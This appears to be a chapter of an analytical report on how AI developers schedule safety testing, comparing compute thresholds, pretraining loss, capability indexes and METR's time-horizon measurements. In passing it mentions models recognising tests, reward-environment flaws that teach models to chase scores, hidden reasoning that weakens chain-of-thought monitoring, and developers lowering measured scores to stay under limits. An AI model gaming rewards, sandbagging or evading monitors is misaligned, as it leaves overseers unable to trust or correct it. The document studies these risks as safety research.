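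OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in its February 2026 system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied the safeguards for that level. This partly serves the purpose of a safety margin without requiring anyone to estimate how large the margin should be.

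System cards also compare models of different sizes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, recent Anthropic cards give automated misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger, although the larger models may also be better at recognizing a test. If a company tests its smaller models first, it can use such a family as a model ladder without extra training. The ladder is imperfect because the models may differ in training method as well as size.

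Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some unreleased models and describes a review before a model enters internal use. Anthropic says one limitation of its case on misalignment is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Reviewing each new model before internal use reduces this risk, but the whole change could still occur between two models if they differ greatly in scale.

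More time and access would help outside testers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on the capabilities of its successors. For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days. For comparison, Apollo had 12 days between its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and the model's release.

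### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many of them far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier. 10²⁶ FLOPs is about 320 times the compute used for GPT-3.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's figure includes post-training. But the word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, so the disclosure doesn't show that its most capable model fell below the limit.

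The disclosure matters for laws that count raw operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem to fall outside that definition, unless Anthropic built them on earlier models whose training also counts. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

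backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters will fail if dangerous models need less compute than their designers assumed. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods get about three times as much from each one. Reproducing Fable 5.0 would then take about 10²⁶. These are guesses, but they show how a fixed limit can become outdated without anyone training a larger model.

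The companies' original rules handled this problem better than the laws do because they used effective compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and raw compute did not grow, effective compute would still rise fourfold in about 15 months. A rule that required testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute would then require a new test, while one based on raw compute never would.

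Effective compute is harder to measure than raw compute. Anthropic's first policy proposed tracking it through capabilities, for example by measuring loss on a test set. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays almost the same. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A developer who measured effective compute by pretraining loss alone would have seen almost no increase.

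A developer could instead calculate effective compute from the capability index. That would include gains from reinforcement learning, but the trigger would then depend on the same kind of capability testing it was supposed to schedule. The index also wouldn't change if a model suddenly gained a skill that the benchmarks don't cover.

### The case for keeping compute triggers

Raw compute still has a practical advantage because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The developer can schedule tests and book outside evaluators months ahead without guessing which ability will appear. Raw compute also doesn't depend on how well testers draw out the model's abilities or whether the model recognizes a test. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, though efficient methods make it a less reliable guide to capability.

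Rules that tie testing to increases in compute are most useful for large pretraining runs, where a company moves furthest from anything it has tested. Anthropic has delayed its next such run from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen alignment and safeguards. Unlike a schedule based only on releases, a compute-based rule would require tests at several points during a run much larger than the last one, even if nobody expected trouble.

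Progress through better algorithms calls for adding other triggers while keeping the one based on compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes an employee of the evaluator METR, writing in a personal capacity, who considers efficiency gains a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. OpenAI's 2023 rule already required tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough as well as after a doubling of effective compute. A developer could test after a set increase in compute, a set time, a major change in training method, or a jump on a capability index, whichever comes first.

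Frequent tests take staff time, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. The EU code's light tests are a reasonable compromise. A developer could run automated tests on a checkpoint at every doubling of compute and keep expert-led tests for larger increases, unexpected results and new models about to enter internal use. Automated tests will miss some transitions, especially narrow ones, but they would give the developer more chances to notice a change before the model is finished.

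## What internal records showed in 2026: OpenAI's loss curve and Anthropic's unreleased models

Outsiders usually see an AI company's models only when it releases them, which leaves gaps of weeks or months in the record. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic filled some of those gaps by publishing the pretraining losses of past models and of some unreleased ones. The nonprofit evaluator METR also studied Anthropic's unreleased models from inside the company. These records have more data points than the list of public releases, but they aren't model ladders, because the models differ in data and training method as well as size.

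### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures every base model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Pachocki linked some of the loss levels to new abilities. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

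| Loss (log-perplexity) | What Pachocki links to it | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A run of major results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further transformative abilities, which he can't name | About 50% |

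OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little for most of the period and then fell quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR put the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times.

OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after about four months. At the 2022–2025 pace, it would reach 0.70 after about one and a half years and 0.68 after about two and a half. A developer who scheduled safety work using the 2022–2025 trend would have expected far more time than it would have at the recent pace.

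Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total error on a passage is 240 nats, its loss is 0.80 per token when the passage is split into 300 tokens and 0.96 when it is split into 250, though its predictions are equally good. But the tokenizer changed well before 2026, so that change can't by itself explain the recent acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artifact, and OpenAI's held-out sample is small.

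### Levels chosen after the fact

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He matched the loss levels to the abilities after seeing what the models did, so the table is a record of past results, and no test has yet shown that it can predict new ones.

The levels are also imprecise. The mathematical results began when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a loss of roughly 0.82. If it was the last model to fail at such problems, the transition point could lie anywhere between those two values. The gap of 0.06 equals nearly three years of progress at the 2022–2025 pace, though it looks small on the graph.

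The record also doesn't show that the lower loss caused the new abilities. OpenAI's reinforcement learning, tools and ways of posing problems were changing too, and any two things that improve over time will appear correlated. thezvi asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability comes from this.

OpenAI could use checkpoints from a single pretraining run to test whether mathematical success rises steadily or suddenly as loss falls. A run that ends at a loss of 0.76 passes through 0.82 and 0.79 on the way. OpenAI could take a checkpoint at each of these three losses, finish it with a short period of falling learning rate, give all three the same post-training, and test them on the same problems. This would take a lot of post-training compute, but no new pretraining run.

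A transition in loss also doesn't yet establish a transition in scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that graph, outsiders can't tell how much more compute would take a model from 0.76 to 0.70, or whether a better algorithm would reach 0.70 with less.

Pachocki extrapolated his expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress, not from a fitted formula for any ability. Equal reductions in loss may not bring equal gains, because some of the code is unpredictable to any model. This sets a floor on the loss, and nobody knows how high it is. If the floor were 0.60, reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.85 would remove 19% of the avoidable error, and reducing it from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. If it were 0.30, the figures would be 10% and 13%. Pachocki expects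 smaller improvements in loss to mean larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Smaller experiments give some support for using loss as a measure of scale. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text, with the same data source, tokenizer and architecture. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value. This happened even with continuous scores, which is evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain some loss thresholds.

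A loss threshold found on one data mixture may not hold for another. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that training data largely determines how loss on one set of text relates to loss on another set or on a task, and that model size and architecture make little difference.

The data mixtures used to train OpenAI's models changed over several years. If a newer mixture contains more code, loss on OpenAI's codebase could fall with little change in other skills. Pachocki notes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

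Microsoft's MAI-2 base model makes it possible to test the idea across companies. Its loss on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokenizer, was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models received equal post-training and one could solve problems that the other couldn't, loss on this code would be failing to measure something important. Other companies use different tokenizers, so Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

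### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible condition is having a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Developers would then agree on the next limit and what they must achieve before crossing it.

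Loss is practical for this purpose because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before reinforcement learning has made the model better at acting on its own. Measuring it also doesn't require guessing which ability will appear next.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that a limit on the base model's loss applies before reinforcement learning, so it misses what that stage adds. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

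Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's capability index, which is based on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but rising index scores. 机器之心 reports the same pattern in some newer Claude models. An unreleased model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a worse loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4.

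The public version of the index, which Epoch AI created, also puts o1 and o3 far ahead of older models, with scores of 142.7 and 147.1. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The two versions of the index use different benchmarks, so a difference of a point or two between them means little.

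### How reinforcement learning moves a loss threshold

A rough calculation shows how far reinforcement learning can move a threshold. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If GPT-4.5's whole gain came from pretraining, a 22-point gain would have required loss to fall by about 0.06. A developer judging by the two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, would therefore have expected o3's score from a base model with a loss of about 0.84.

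If the developer had set a loss limit of 0.85 to keep models below that level of ability, o3 would have exceeded the level while its loss was still more than 0.05 above the limit. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation estimates the effect of pretraining from only two models, whose post-training also differed. But it is clear that better reinforcement learning can let a model reach the same ability at a higher loss, which makes a fixed limit too permissive.

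The limit could still be useful. If reinforcement learning works better on stronger base models, as Pachocki's account suggests, loss still helps predict what a model can do after post-training. But a developer would have to re-estimate the relation between loss and capability whenever the post-training method changed, much as Howe had to recheck internal warning signals after changing a training method.

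Kaplan's objection is decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on other measurements as well. He wrote that loss doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. The remaining disagreement is about how much the limits should depend on loss.

### Ways to evade a limit, and Anthropic's alternative

The second drawback is that developers could easily raise the measured loss. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the test text's format differ from the training text's. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that such choices can raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. A base model with a loss of 0.69 would need an increase of only 0.01 to stay within a limit of 0.70, which means giving the right token about 1% less probability.

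Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse loss does a company little commercial harm. To lower a capability index, a company has to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching misreporting. This argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because no customer sees their scores and the company could lower them by putting less effort into elicitation.

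The third drawback Kaplan describes is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models trained with much more reinforcement learning. They might even move next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't cover it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend.

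As support, Kaplan points to the lower misalignment scores of Anthropic's larger models, though he calls this evidence preliminary. But he acknowledges that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their chains of thought less useful for monitoring. He thinks stronger monitoring models can make up for some of this.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indexes measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and access for embedded outside evaluators. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successors.

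The two companies' measures would work better together than separately. A rule that applied at a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. The loss condition could take effect before reinforcement learning began, and the index could detect gains from that stage. Neither measure would detect a narrow new skill that barely changed its average.

### A single step at Mythos, or a faster trend

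Claude Mythos Preview jumped above Anthropic's earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7 then fell back to within about one point of it. From the public models alone, one could conclude that Mythos was a single large step and that progress had otherwise continued at its usual pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers this a valid reading of the public data but says that unreleased models rule it out.

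The December figures reported by 机器之心 make it possible to check this. The first column of scores in the next table starts with Fable 5 in June, after Mythos, and continues at the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year. The starting score already includes any one-time gain at Mythos.

| Month in 2026 | Expected at the earlier pace | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 169.9 | 169.9 (Fable 5) | |
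| August | 172.5 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 175.8 |
| September | 173.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 181.8 |
| November | 176.4 | | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 scored two to four points above the expected line, which might be due to noise or the choice of benchmarks. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. That is almost six points above the line if the model is dated to September, as 机器之心 has it, but only three if it is dated to November, when Anthropic announced it. The unreleased model from November scored almost ten points above the line. These results don't fit a single step at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace.

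The dates somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Companies test models before release, so an unreleased model enters the record sooner than it would have as a product. From June to November, the best scores rose at a rate of 39 points a year. If the strongest unreleased model had entered two months later, the rate would have been 28, still about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

A faster trend on an index of many benchmarks can still hide abrupt changes in individual skills. The extra models make a single jump in Anthropic's overall trend unlikely, but they don't show where any one skill changed abruptly. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish task-by-task results for the same models.

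### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had made a more careful estimate before these figures came out. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

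The unreleased models were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they finished training between July and October. METR also learned of an unreleased model from 2022. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the newer unreleased models account for the difference.

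So the extra models changed the central estimate only modestly. They had more effect on the shape of the curve, because they showed that the faster pace continued after Mythos.

METR's interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean almost no acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It also cautions that the index is weighted toward tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, it judges that progress sped up to about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

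METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. This estimate is much harder to check than the index trend. Employees with access to the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. A person can finish individual tasks faster without speeding up the whole company by as much.

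Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

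Kaplan's December charts let outsiders see the scores of three unreleased models and test different explanations of the trend, but they still can't check the evidence on what caused the trend. A company could make such a record more useful, without revealing its training methods, by publishing each model's date, its score on every benchmark, and how much effort went into elicitation.

### When tests run out of hard tasks

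Testing more models helps only if the test can distinguish between them. Earlier sections described models that all scored zero although their true success rates differed. A similar problem arises when models solve nearly everything, because further improvement then has little effect on the score.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond the available data, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

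Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. The next table shows how its estimated horizon depends on its success rate on eight-hour tasks, the longest in this made-up test.

| Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 65% | 18 hours |
| 70% | 29 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |

With 31 long tasks, a change of five percentage points means one or two more successes, so a couple of lucky runs could double the estimate. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours might score almost the same, which would make a large jump between them hard to see.

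In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number expected to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated time horizon was 5.3 hours, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. METR warned that the new set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

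The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that 13-fold range represents about 15 months of progress, so the test couldn't show whether Opus 4.6 was on the trend or far ahead of it.

METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's time horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports it as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The time-horizon test therefore could not give a precise estimate for the same model where the capability index suggested a jump.

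An index that combines many benchmarks delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch's index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In a standard version, a model of ability $\theta$ succeeds on an item of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The information that one item gives about ability is $a^2 p(1-p)$. An item that a model passes 98% of the time gives about one-thirteenth as much information as one it passes half the time. As models improve, the index depends increasingly on the few benchmarks that are still hard, and a limit based on it needs a steady supply of new ones.

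New tasks can change a model's measured capability even when the model hasn't changed. When METR expanded its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Someone who plotted old models on the old tasks and new models on the new ones could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. METR retested 14 of its 33 models, including older ones, on the new set. It left out others partly because they were no longer available or needed major changes to the testing software.

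METR updated its tests again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models and describes capabilities in its title as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

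Scores on that last test have plenty of room to rise, but a score of zero doesn't show how close the models are to a useful design. Repeated sampling would help less than it does with code, because METR's staff would have to read every attempt. A finer scale for partly useful designs could show progress sooner, if different graders agreed on the scores.
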